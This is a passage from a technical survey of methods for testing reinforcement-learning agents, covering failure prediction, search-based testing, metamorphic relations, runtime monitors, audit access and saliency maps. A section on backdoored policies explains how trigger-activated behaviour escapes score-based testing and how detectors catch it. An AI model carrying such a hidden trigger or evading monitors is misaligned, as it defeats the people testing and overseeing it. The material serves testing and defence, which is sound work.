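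The predicted probabilities don't have to be accurate for the search to work. If an early version of the agent falls 1,000 times as often as the final one from every posture, a predictor trained on the early version gives probabilities that are 1,000 times too high for the final one, but it still ranks the postures correctly.

### Estimating the failure rate

The share of failures in such a search greatly overstates how often the agent fails in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects this by giving less weight to starts that the test includes too often. If a start $x$ normally occurs with probability $p(x)$ and the test uses it with probability $q(x)$, the estimated failure rate after $n$ episodes is

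$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, C_t$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if episode $t$ failed and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose 1 percent of starts are hard, and the agent fails in 4 percent of those and in none of the others. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004. A random test of 1,000 episodes includes about 10 hard starts and has a 67 percent chance of showing no failures. If the tester instead uses hard starts in half the episodes, each hard start has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary start 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The 500 hard starts produce about 20 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0004.

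The estimate is right on average for any choice of $q$, because $q$ cancels out:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the agent fails from start $x$. The only condition is that every start that can cause a failure has a nonzero chance of being selected.

A poor predictor therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make any single estimate unreliable. If one of the 500 ordinary starts in the example also led to a failure, that failure would have a weight of 1.98 and would raise the estimate from 0.0004 to about 0.0024. If such failures are very rare, most tests will miss them and underestimate the failure rate, while a few will greatly overestimate it.

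Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. If two starts are equally likely under $p$ but one is 100 times as likely to fail, it should therefore be tested only 10 times as often. They don't know the true $f$, so they use the predictor's output instead.

With this method, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. For driving, the method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. Estimating a rate takes many more episodes than finding one failure, because the test has to cover all the ways the agent fails.

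The method also helps a developer choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 never failed, so the results couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor-based test was more than three times as reliable as the one that would be chosen with random testing.

### When the final agent fails differently

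The main assumption is that the final agent fails in ways related to the failures of its predecessors. This is plausible for a humanoid, because a posture that is hard to balance early in training probably remains hard. It is less plausible for faults that training creates. A driving agent that learns to cut corners late in training may crash on bends where its slower predecessors were safe, and nothing in the log would indicate this. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. They suggest running a random test alongside it, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

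The search also stays within the training distribution. In CoinRun, every training level has the coin at the right-hand end, so searching those levels would not reveal that the agent ignores it. KataGo's games normally start from an empty board, and the cyclic attack depends on the opponent's later moves, so a predictor that uses only starting situations could not identify the games in which the attack occurs.

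### Genetic search and recorded failures

Genetic search keeps a population of test cases, alters and recombines them at random, and retains the ones that score best. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) used genetic search on whole episodes. Their method, STARLA, recombines sequences of states and actions, and guides the search with a learned model that predicts which episodes contain a fault. An episode counts as a failure if the agent breaks a stated requirement, such as avoiding obstacles, regardless of its reward.

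Learning from raw states would take too many examples, so STARLA groups similar states. It takes the agent's Q-values, which estimate the return from each available action, divides each by a fixed number $d$, and rounds up. Two states belong to the same group if the results match for every action, so a larger $d$ makes the groups coarser. With $d = 5$, a state with Q-values of 12 and 31 falls into the same group as one with 14 and 33. This works well if the agent's estimates reflect real danger. If the agent gives a doomed position the same values as a safe one, as KataGo does with its rings, both fall into the same group and the model can't distinguish them.

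Zolfagharian and colleagues tested their method, STARLA, on agents that balance a pole on a cart and drive a weak car up a hill. It found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes. They also extracted rules that describe the faulty episodes, which could help a developer see when the agent fails. They describe STARLA as needing only the training data, but it reads the agent's Q-values, which is a form of gray-box access.

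Biagiola and Tonella (2023) developed INDAGO in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. Like Uesato and colleagues, they train a predictor on starts and results from the training log. INDAGO then modifies recorded failures to raise the predicted probability of failure further. It can reach starts that random draws would rarely produce, but the tester no longer knows how likely each start was to be selected, so importance sampling can't turn the results into a failure rate.

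INDAGO varied the parking layout, the humanoid's starting posture and the shape of the road. It found an average of 3 failures in parking, 12 with the humanoid and 10 in driving, compared with 1, 1 and 2 from replaying the starting conditions used in training. Biagiola and Tonella then trained the agents further on the conditions that had caused failures, and the agents learned to complete them, so the failures came from faults in the policies rather than from impossible tasks.

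A search that only maximizes the predicted probability of failure may keep finding the same weakness. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) therefore extends INDAGO with a second objective that rewards differences between test cases.

### Outdated results and repeated failures

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, found that earlier studies had evaluated their predictors against results in the training log, although the agent had often changed since then. Old results are useful for training a predictor, but they don't establish what the final agent does. Xu and colleagues therefore reran thousands of starting situations from the logs with the final agents.

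| Task | Starts rerun | Failures that now passed | Passes that now failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% → 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% → 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% → 12.8% |

At a failure rate of 2.6 percent, Parking had about 118 recorded failures, and about 60 percent of them did not recur when rerun. The share was similar for Humanoid. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since the researchers reran each start only once and the same start can lead to different results. In Humanoid, nearly equal numbers of starts changed from failure to success and from success to failure, which also suggests chance.

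Searches that start from recorded failures can also return those failures and count them again. Xu and colleagues saw this in their own method. In one set of DonkeyCar runs, a genetic search produced an average of 36.8 failures, of which 33.0 were exact repeats from the log. They therefore count a failure only if its start doesn't match that of any logged failure to four decimal places. A failure with a slightly different start would still count as new, so they also group the failures by how the agent behaved.

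Their method, DreamTest, replaces the simple failure predictor with a world model, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold step by step. The world model learns from the observations, actions and rewards in the training log, and it also learns to imitate the agent. For each possible start, the program generates several imagined episodes without running the simulator or the real agent. The failure score is

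$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t e_{k,t}\, y_{k,t}$$

where $K$ is the number of imagined episodes, $e_{k,t}$ is the probability that episode $k$ ends at step $t$, and $y_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability of failure at that step. If an imagined drive has a 70 percent chance of ending at a sharp bend, with a 90 percent probability of failure there, and otherwise ends at the finish with a 10 percent probability of failure, its score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

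Each method could propose 50 starts, which Xu and colleagues then ran in the real simulator. A parking attempt failed if the car collided or didn't park, the humanoid failed if it fell, and the DonkeyCar failed if it left the road. Using an average of ten world models, DreamTest found at best 14.5 new failures in Parking, 21.5 in Humanoid and 12.2 in DonkeyCar. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the Humanoid difference could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one new failure in Parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four in Humanoid.

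Imagined episodes helped most where failure depended on a long sequence of events. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained network but removed the imagined episodes, a standard measure of how well it ranked failures above passes fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar. Random ranking would score about 0.115. In Humanoid, the score hardly changed, probably because the starting posture largely determines whether the agent falls.

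The imagined episodes were often inaccurate. In DonkeyCar, for example, an imagined car could keep driving past the point where the real one crashed. These errors matter less because the program uses the scores only to select which starts to run, and the simulator run shows whether the agent fails.

### Testing the hardest cases first

A training log isn't always available, and the reward may not help the search either. In a standard pole-balancing task, an agent gets one point for every step until the pole falls, up to 500. Every successful episode scores 500, so the score doesn't distinguish a near miss from an easy success.

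Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) propose Prior Random Testing in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A person first specifies which starting conditions should be hardest, such as a pole that is already tilting and moving fast. The program then spreads its tests as evenly as it can while giving those conditions priority. For each new test, it looks for the point farthest from all earlier ones. For example, if a setting runs from 0 to 1 and the program has tested 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, it tests values near 1 next, because 1 is 0.3 away from the nearest earlier test, while 0.5, the middle of the largest gap, is only 0.2 away.

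This procedure favors extreme values, which suits most of the tasks in the study. In Mountain Car, however, a car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill, and the hardest start should be standing still at the bottom of the valley. Lin and colleagues therefore remap the settings so that the program begins in the middle.

The table shows the average number of tests until the first failure. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz are fuzzers, which repeatedly modify earlier tests. MDPFuzz favors tests with low rewards or unfamiliar sequences of states, and CureFuzz uses a measure of curiosity. Their numbers don't include the 2,000 successful test cases that each received beforehand.

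| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 |
| Lunar landing | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 |

A run failed if the pole fell, the lander crashed, the car didn't reach the flag within 200 steps, or the humanoid fell. In pole balancing, both fuzzers did worse than random testing. In lunar landing, some successful starts had low rewards and drew the fuzzers away from the real failures. In Mountain Car, starts near the failures also had low rewards, so MDPFuzz found the failures quickly. The failures there lay some distance from the middle, where Lin and colleagues had expected them. The advantage over CureFuzz in Humanoid could be due to chance.

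These results depend on the agent's failures occurring on hard tasks, as they often did here. For agents trained with several different algorithms, failures clustered near the hardest starts, although some agents also had isolated failures elsewhere. This approach would work poorly for many Atari agents, which failed when the cars in Freeway stopped or the opponent in Pong stood still. A tester looking for the hardest version would have made the cars faster and the opponent better. Spreading the tests evenly offers some protection, but only if the tester varies the speed of the cars.

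### Football positions that expose weaknesses

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a leading agent for the simulated football game Google Research Football. TiZero had trained for 45 days, largely by self-play. The paper's method, MADRID, varies the positions of the ball and all 20 outfield players, then lets the teams play for up to 128 steps.

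A conceded goal isn't necessarily a fault, since some positions are almost hopeless. MADRID therefore estimates regret, the gap between the best possible result and the agent's own. The best possible result is unknown, so the program lets another policy, called the reference, take over TiZero's side:

$$\text{estimated regret} = V(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero})$$

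Here $V(A, B)$ is the average result for $A$ when it plays $B$ from that position, with 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 for no goal. If the reference scores in three of four attempts and nobody scores in the fourth, its value is 0.75. If TiZero scores once and concedes once in its four attempts, its value is 0 and the estimated regret is 0.75.

The program divides the field into 160 cells and assigns each position to the cell containing the ball. For each cell and each reference policy, it keeps the position with the highest regret so far. It repeatedly picks a stored position, shifts the players and ball slightly at random, and stores the new position if it has higher regret than the one currently in its cell. Keeping separate positions for each cell prevents one very bad position in front of the goal from displacing different mistakes in midfield.

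MADRID found positions in which weaker policies did better than TiZero. TiZero was ineffective near the opponent's goal, handled the offside rule badly, and sometimes scored own goals. These positions are more useful to a developer than a win rate, since each one is paired with a policy that does better there than TiZero.

The reference policies also limit what MADRID can find. Of the 51 in the study, 48 were earlier versions of TiZero and three were the game's built-in bots. If TiZero has had a weakness throughout its training, its earlier versions will probably share it, and only the bots could reveal it. The estimates are also noisy because each uses only four repetitions. Keeping the highest of many noisy estimates favors those that are high by chance, so a developer should rerun a position before treating it as a fault. As with the extra stones in Go, some of the positions may never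 arise in a real match.

### The problem of the failure criterion

All these methods can find only the failures that their criteria detect. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a car that gets a higher reward for arriving early. Ignoring a stop sign would increase its reward, so a search for low rewards would lead away from the fault. STARLA's requirement-based criterion avoids this problem, but it would miss a car that obeys every rule and arrives an hour late.

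Wang and Xie (2026) show in *FairTest* how a new criterion can expose failures that a team's total reward hides. In one of their games, three predators chase a prey, and each loses reward in proportion to its distance from the prey. They measure how evenly the rewards $x_i$ of the $N$ agents are distributed with Jain's fairness index:

$$\text{JFI} = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i x_i^2}$$

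If each of the three predators ends with −40, the index is 1. If two end with −10 and the third, which lagged far behind, ends with −100, the total is still −120 but the index is 14,400 / 30,600, or about 0.47. An episode fails if the index is at or below a set threshold. FairTest found on average 221 percent more such failures than the strongest competing method. Whether they are real faults depends on the task. A robot that stands idle while the others are overloaded wastes capacity, but a predator that stays back to cut off an escape route might be helping the group.

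For many situations, nobody can say in advance what the right action is. Metamorphic testing avoids this difficulty by comparing two runs. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), whose open-source tool *Gimitest* supports such tests, define a metamorphic relation as a rule of the form

$$r_{\text{in}}(x, y) \;\Rightarrow\; r_{\text{out}}(P(x), P(y))$$

If inputs $x$ and $y$ are related in a certain way, the program's outputs $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ must also be related in a certain way. For example, an agent landing a spacecraft should use more thrust if gravity increases. The simplest relations involve changes that shouldn't affect the right action, such as repainting the cars in Freeway or adding a meaningless stone in Go.

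A metamorphic test might have revealed the shortcut in Pong before anyone suspected it. A program could move each object on the screen in turn, leave the ball's path unchanged, and record whether the agent's paddle still goes to the right place. Someone would still have to choose which objects to move and recognize that moving the opponent's paddle shouldn't change where the ball arrives.

A relation can also link easy and hard versions of a task. An agent that passes a hard version should also pass it with an obstacle removed. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents violated this relation. But a single violation may be due to chance. If an agent passes each version 90 percent of the time, it will pass the hard one and fail the easy one in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent of comparisons. The tester therefore has to run both versions repeatedly or hold the game's randomness fixed.

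A policy that breaks a valid relation must have a fault, but it can also be faulty without breaking one. For example, a landing agent that never fires its engines treats every situation and its mirror image alike, and crashes in both. Gross and colleagues also warn that many relations are too trivial or too loose to reveal faults.

### Predicting failures during play

A failure predictor can also monitor an agent after release. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian and Abdellatif, 2023) describes a black-box monitor that uses an agent's behavior during an episode to predict whether it will violate a safety requirement. Like STARLA, it groups similar states to make learning easier. In three standard test tasks, it predicted violations accurately with few false alarms, typically about halfway through the episode. In a real system, that could leave time to stop the agent or hand control to a person.

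When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an agent fails in one episode out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 95 percent of the failures but also raises an alarm in 1 percent of successful episodes. In 100,000 episodes, it gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so about nine out of ten alarms are false. This many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only slows a robot down, but not if it ends a game.

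A monitor trained on known failures may miss new kinds, for the same reason that Uesato's predictor can. The agent's own estimates aren't a safe substitute, since KataGo often estimates a high chance of winning until just before it loses the ring.

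## What observed behavior cannot reveal about a policy

When a search for failures finds none, the tester has a record of situations and the actions the agent took in them. This record alone can't show what the agent will do in other situations, because many different policies could have produced it.

### Counting the policies that fit

Suppose a game presents its agent with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether a door is open or an enemy is near. They can combine in $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 ways. A tester tries 10,000 of these situations, and the agent picks the right one of four actions every time. That leaves 1,038,576 situations. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, but it could take any of the four actions in each untested one. The number of deterministic policies that fit the record is therefore

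$$4^{1{,}038{,}576} \approx 10^{625{,}285}$$

In any untested situation, exactly a quarter of these policies take any given action. If the policies were all equally likely, 10,000 correct answers would give no information about the next answer.

Most of these policies are implausible for a trained network. A small network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{320{,}000}$ policies, or about $10^{96{,}330}$, which is a tiny fraction of the policies in the count. Networks also tend to treat similar situations alike, so an agent that has learned to open doors in thousands of varied situations will probably open them in most others.

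Choosing the tests at random also helps, regardless of how the agent learned. A policy that errs in half of all situations would almost certainly fail at least one of 10,000 random tests. Since this policy passed all 10,000, the reasoning behind the $3/n$ rule gives 95 percent confidence that it errs in at most about 310 of the million situations.

But we can't tell from either argument in which situations the policy errs. Even among policies with at most 310 errors, the number that fit the record has more than 1,300 digits. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as knowledge of the training, more tests or an examination of the network. An opponent who can steer the game needs only one error to exploit the policy.

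The tester could try every combination of 20 features, but 60 features have more than $10^{18}$ combinations, which would take over 36,000 years to check at a million per second.

### Equal scores, different policies

The best-known evidence that this matters in practice comes from outside games. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. In one experiment, they trained the same image-recognition network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing only the random seed each time. They then tested all 50 on ordinary and distorted photographs.

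| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of which networks would perform best on distorted ones.

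Most of the drop in accuracy was common to all 50 networks, though. Pixelation lowered their accuracy by 56 points on average, far more than the networks differed from one another. Underspecification explains why one network does worse than another trained the same way, but not why they all do badly.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which a misleading cue improves the training score, so every well-trained model should rely on it. The toy version of Pong can show both. When the ball is always visible, the random seed may determine which cue a policy follows, but when the ball flickers, training favors the paddle as a cue in every run.

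In the same study, ten models for detecting a diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting weights of their last training stage. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the four types of camera in the training data, but their reliability differed markedly on a fifth type.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found a similar effect in policies that control a simulated taxi, which has to deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. They trained 100 networks to imitate an optimal policy for completing five jobs, again changing only the random seed. They compared the results using a model checker, a program that worked out every state each policy could reach and how likely it was to get there, rather than relying on sample trips.

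Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine groups that failed at least some of the time. Gross and colleagues then tested five of the 82 that weighted the inputs differently on more jobs. The table shows their probability of success.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
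| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

No amount of testing on the five-job task could have distinguished these policies, because they behaved the same way in every state they could reach. The number of completed jobs is one of each network's inputs, so a sixth job probably produces a value the networks hadn't learned to handle. The study doesn't test this explanation. Its policies also learned by imitation rather than from rewards.

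Reinforcement learning produces such differences too. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot policies trained to insert a peg into a hole. With some random seeds, the policy learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation, but it needed such precise timing that it was prone to fail on the real robot. The researchers therefore trained several policies, added random noise to their actions, and kept the one that still succeeded most often. Success under noise correlated well with success on the real robot, so this simple test helped them choose between policies that couldn't be told apart in ordinary simulation.

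Another approach is to make separate training runs agree. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from policies that choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return of the action and $\alpha$, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Suppose one run estimates the returns of two actions at 10 and 9, while another estimates them at 9 and 10. At a temperature of 0.1, each run almost always takes the action that the other almost never takes. At a temperature of 10, they take the first action 52.5 and 47.5 percent of the time, so a small disagreement about returns no longer produces opposite behavior.

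Hussing and colleagues prove that a high enough temperature keeps two such policies close together. In practice, the estimates from one run aren't available to another, so their method trains two critics within each run. It raises the temperature where their estimates differ and lowers it as they converge. On 18 simulated control tasks, this made the differences between runs about 100 times smaller without reducing final performance, although training took somewhat longer.

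Comparisons between training runs measure agreement only in states that the trained policies visit. Two policies can agree closely in those states and still act differently in a state that neither has visited. They can also share a fault, which comparing them won't reveal.

### Policies with a backdoor

Unlike the accidental differences between policies described so far, a backdoor is introduced deliberately. A policy with a backdoor plays normally until a particular trigger appears, and then acts as the attacker intended. The trigger can be a pattern in the observation or a sequence of actions by another player. If the trigger is a single situation in the 20-feature game, 10,000 random tests have about a 1 percent chance of including it.

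*BehaviorGuard* (2026), a study of defenses, describes a backdoored policy as indistinguishable from a clean one on ordinary inputs. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical limit on how much a backdoor changes an agent's return when the trigger is absent.

A small change in performance is hard to detect from scores. Suppose a backdoor lowers the average score by one hundredth of the standard deviation between games. A tester would need about 157,000 games with the suspect agent, and as many with a clean copy, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Someone who has downloaded an agent usually has no clean copy. If the two policies behave identically without the trigger, no number of games without it will reveal the backdoor.

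*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) nevertheless reports a method that detects backdoors from an agent's states and actions alone. The method first records 20,000 episodes in an environment without the trigger and fits a statistical model to them. During later play, it gives each step a higher score when the state and action are unlike the recorded ones.

Tests of the backdoor detection method covered three Atari games and four two-player games with simulated bodies. The average AUROC was 0.856 for triggers in the observation and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's actions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen step with an active backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen normal step, so guessing would give 0.5. In Pong, against the most recent type of backdoor, the method caught 75 percent of the affected steps but also flagged 10 percent of the normal ones, or about 20 false alarms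 in an episode with 200 normal steps.

These results are compatible with the limit that Vyas and colleagues derive, because that limit applies while the trigger is absent. Guo and Huang measure how well their method recognizes a backdoor once the trigger has appeared. They need clean episodes to establish what is normal, but those episodes don't reveal whether the agent has a backdoor.

*BehaviorGuard* also monitors the agent during play, but it uses action probabilities. For each action, it subtracts the average probability in clean play from the current probability, divides the difference by the usual standard deviation and squares the result. It then halves the sum over all actions. If an action normally has a probability of 30 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and suddenly reaches 80 percent, it alone contributes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^2 = 50$. An ordinary deviation of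 5 points would contribute 0.5.

A tester can also look for the trigger before release. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses tree search to look for opponent behavior that activates a backdoor. In two simulated racing games, it succeeded in 99.7 and 94.6 percent of trials, each limited to 1,000 episodes. Ordinary play never activated the backdoor, so the fault was visible only to a tester who searched for it, as with KataGo's rings. A search over opponents' actions could miss other kinds of trigger, such as a pattern on the screen.

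### Forcing chess models to break the rules

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, compared several ways of searching for failures, with different levels of access. They trained 24 networks to continue written records of chess games. The networks learn from sequences of moves, not from rewards, and are not given the rules. A network fails if it continues a legal sequence of moves with an illegal move.

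The networks with the most training data looked very reliable by an ordinary test: between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of their moves were legal. But if errors are independent, a network with a 99.75 percent rate would still fail about 16 percent of games in which it has to make 70 moves, by playing at least one illegal move.

In the adversarial test, an attacking program played White and could make only legal moves. It succeeded if the network replied with an illegal move. The program played 1,000 games against each network, starting each game from a different opening in that network's training data.

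The most successful attack played the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. This needed gray-box access to the network's output probabilities. Another attack needed white-box access because it used a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activations. The probe estimated which piece, if any, stood on each of the 64 squares, and the attack played the move that made this estimate most wrong.

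The table shows how often each attack succeeded against two networks that had learned only to predict the next move. One had trained on 10 million games of random legal moves, and the other on 16 million games between people. In the last column, each game began with 60 random legal moves.

| How the attacker chose its moves | Random games | Human games | Human games, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|
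| Legal move the network rated most likely | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Random legal move | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Legal move the network rated least likely | 52% | about 7% | 37% |
| Largest error in the board probe | 54% | about 6% | 25% |
| Highest probability of an illegal reply | 97% | about 39% | 86% |

The network trained on human games seemed fairly robust until games started from unfamiliar positions. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it had learned to keep to familiar, sensible play rather than learning the general rules for moving pieces. Many of the 24 networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data. This fault can't show up in tests on games of 150 moves or fewer.

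The attack on the probe did worse than random moves against both networks. The probe usually read the board correctly even when the network made an illegal move. For the network trained on random games, only 14 percent of the illegal moves in this attack would have been legal on the board as the probe read it. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which change in the activations would improve the probe's answer and which would improve the predicted move. The two directions were almost at right angles in all 24 networks. The activations contained the information about the board, but the choice of move apparently depended little on the part that the probe read.

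This is a useful warning about probes, but it doesn't show that white-box access is worse than gray-box access, because anyone who can read the activations can also read the output probabilities and use the better attack. The study tested only one simple kind of probe, on the last layer of one type of network. A method that found the computation behind the moves might do much better.

### How much access an audit needs

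Researchers disagree about how much access outside auditors should have. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are insufficient. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so the results depend on their guesses about which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can correct the system's behavior on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box access also prevents auditors from testing components separately, such as a Go program's network and its search.

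White-box access allows stronger attacks. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the system toward failure, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also retrain the system to check for dormant abilities. If these attacks fail, that is better evidence of robustness than if weaker ones fail. Casper and colleagues note that companies have lobbied against such access. They cite Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and they call this claim unsubstantiated.

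Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. If an auditor records a failure, the system certainly produced it. Evidence from inside the system is less conclusive, because someone still has to show that what was found there affects behavior. For example, an auditor who relied on the chess probe would have concluded that the network kept track of the board and might have expected legal moves.

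Black-box tests also don't depend on how the system works, so an auditor can run the same test after the developer replaces a convolutional network with a transformer. In some of Guo and Huang's experiments, the backdoor was in the software around the agent's network and not in its weights. Their monitor worked just as well because it used only states and actions, while several methods that try to reconstruct the trigger did no better than chance. Examining the weights alone would presumably have missed the backdoor too, but the access to source code that Casper and colleagues recommend could have exposed it.

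The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough, because it can't establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They suggest adding gray-box information, such as output probabilities, where necessary. But they doubt that auditors often need the whole training process, partly because audits tailored to every system would be slow and expensive. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the scrutiny a system requires.

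Evidence from games suggests that fairly modest access can be enough to find a failure. The cyclic attack on KataGo did not require access to the model's weights, and the best attack on the chess networks required only their output probabilities. One reproducible failure proves that a fault exists, however the tester found it. White-box access could matter more when a search finds no failures, if internal analysis can trace enough of the computation to rule out particular faults.

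Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test, in which the starting presumption determines who has to supply the evidence. Suppose a regulator accepts no more than one failure in 1,000 games. If it presumes that an agent meets this standard, ten games without a failure give it no reason to object. If it presumes that the agent falls short, the developer needs about 3,000 games without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the agent meets the standard. To claim that the agent is also reliable against opponents who look for weaknesses, the developer would have to show that capable attackers had tried to exploit it and failed.

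## Heat maps and readable policies as explanations

With white-box access, a tester can try to find out why an agent chose an action. For game agents that see a screen, the most common tool is the saliency map, a heat map that marks the parts of the screen that an action seems to depend on most. Researchers also turn policies into rules that a person can read. Both approaches have exposed faults that the agents' scores didn't show, but both have also given misleading pictures of policies.

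### How a saliency map is computed

For each action, a policy network calculates a number from the pixels on the screen, and a higher number makes the action more likely. Let $f(x)$ be the number for "up" on screen $x$. A gradient method computes

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

for each pixel $x_i$, which is how strongly $f$ would react if that pixel became slightly brighter. A perturbation method changes part of the screen to get an altered screen $x'$, and measures $|f(x) - f(x')|$. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a version for Atari agents that blurs one small region at a time. Others work on whole objects. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that finds the objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them.

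Gradient maps and perturbation maps can disagree. Suppose $f$ depends on a single pixel and equals its brightness up to 1, but stays at 1 for anything brighter. If the ball gives the pixel a brightness of 2, a slight change in brightness doesn't change $f$, so the gradient is zero and the gradient map leaves the ball unmarked. Erasing the ball lowers $f$ from 1 to 0, so a perturbation map marks it.

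Both kinds of map show only how sensitive the network's output is to each part of the screen, not what the network computes from it. Blurring a patch may also create a screen the game could never produce, and the network's reaction to it may then have little to do with how it normally plays.

### The map of the Pong agent

The saliency maps that Delfosse and colleagues made of Pong agents marked the ball and both paddles, although the agents steered by the opponent's paddle. The maps may still have correctly shown what the agents were sensitive to. Suppose a policy aims at height $m \cdot e$, where $e$ is the height of the opponent's paddle and $m$ is 1 if the ball is approaching and 0 otherwise. If the ball is approaching and the opponent's paddle is at 40, the policy aims at 40. Erasing the ball changes the aim to 0, and so does erasing the opponent's paddle if $e$ then reads as 0, so a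 perturbation map marks both equally. But if only the ball moves up by 20 pixels, the aim stays at 40 and the agent may miss.

A standard check of such maps would not have detected this. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that researchers often remove the features an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent plays, taking a larger drop as a sign of a better explanation. Removing the ball and the opponent's paddle would ruin this agent's play, so the map would score well.

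The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews evidence that filling them with a fixed value can distort the comparison. It also cites older tests in which some methods were insensitive to the network's weights, so those methods' maps may show little about what the network has learned.

### Testing claims in Breakout and Amidar

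In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used saliency maps of game agents. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

They then turned three claims of their own into predictions and tested them on agents trained with A2C, another actor-critic algorithm. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can edit the game's state and the game then draws the matching screen. This avoids the unnatural patches that perturbation methods create.

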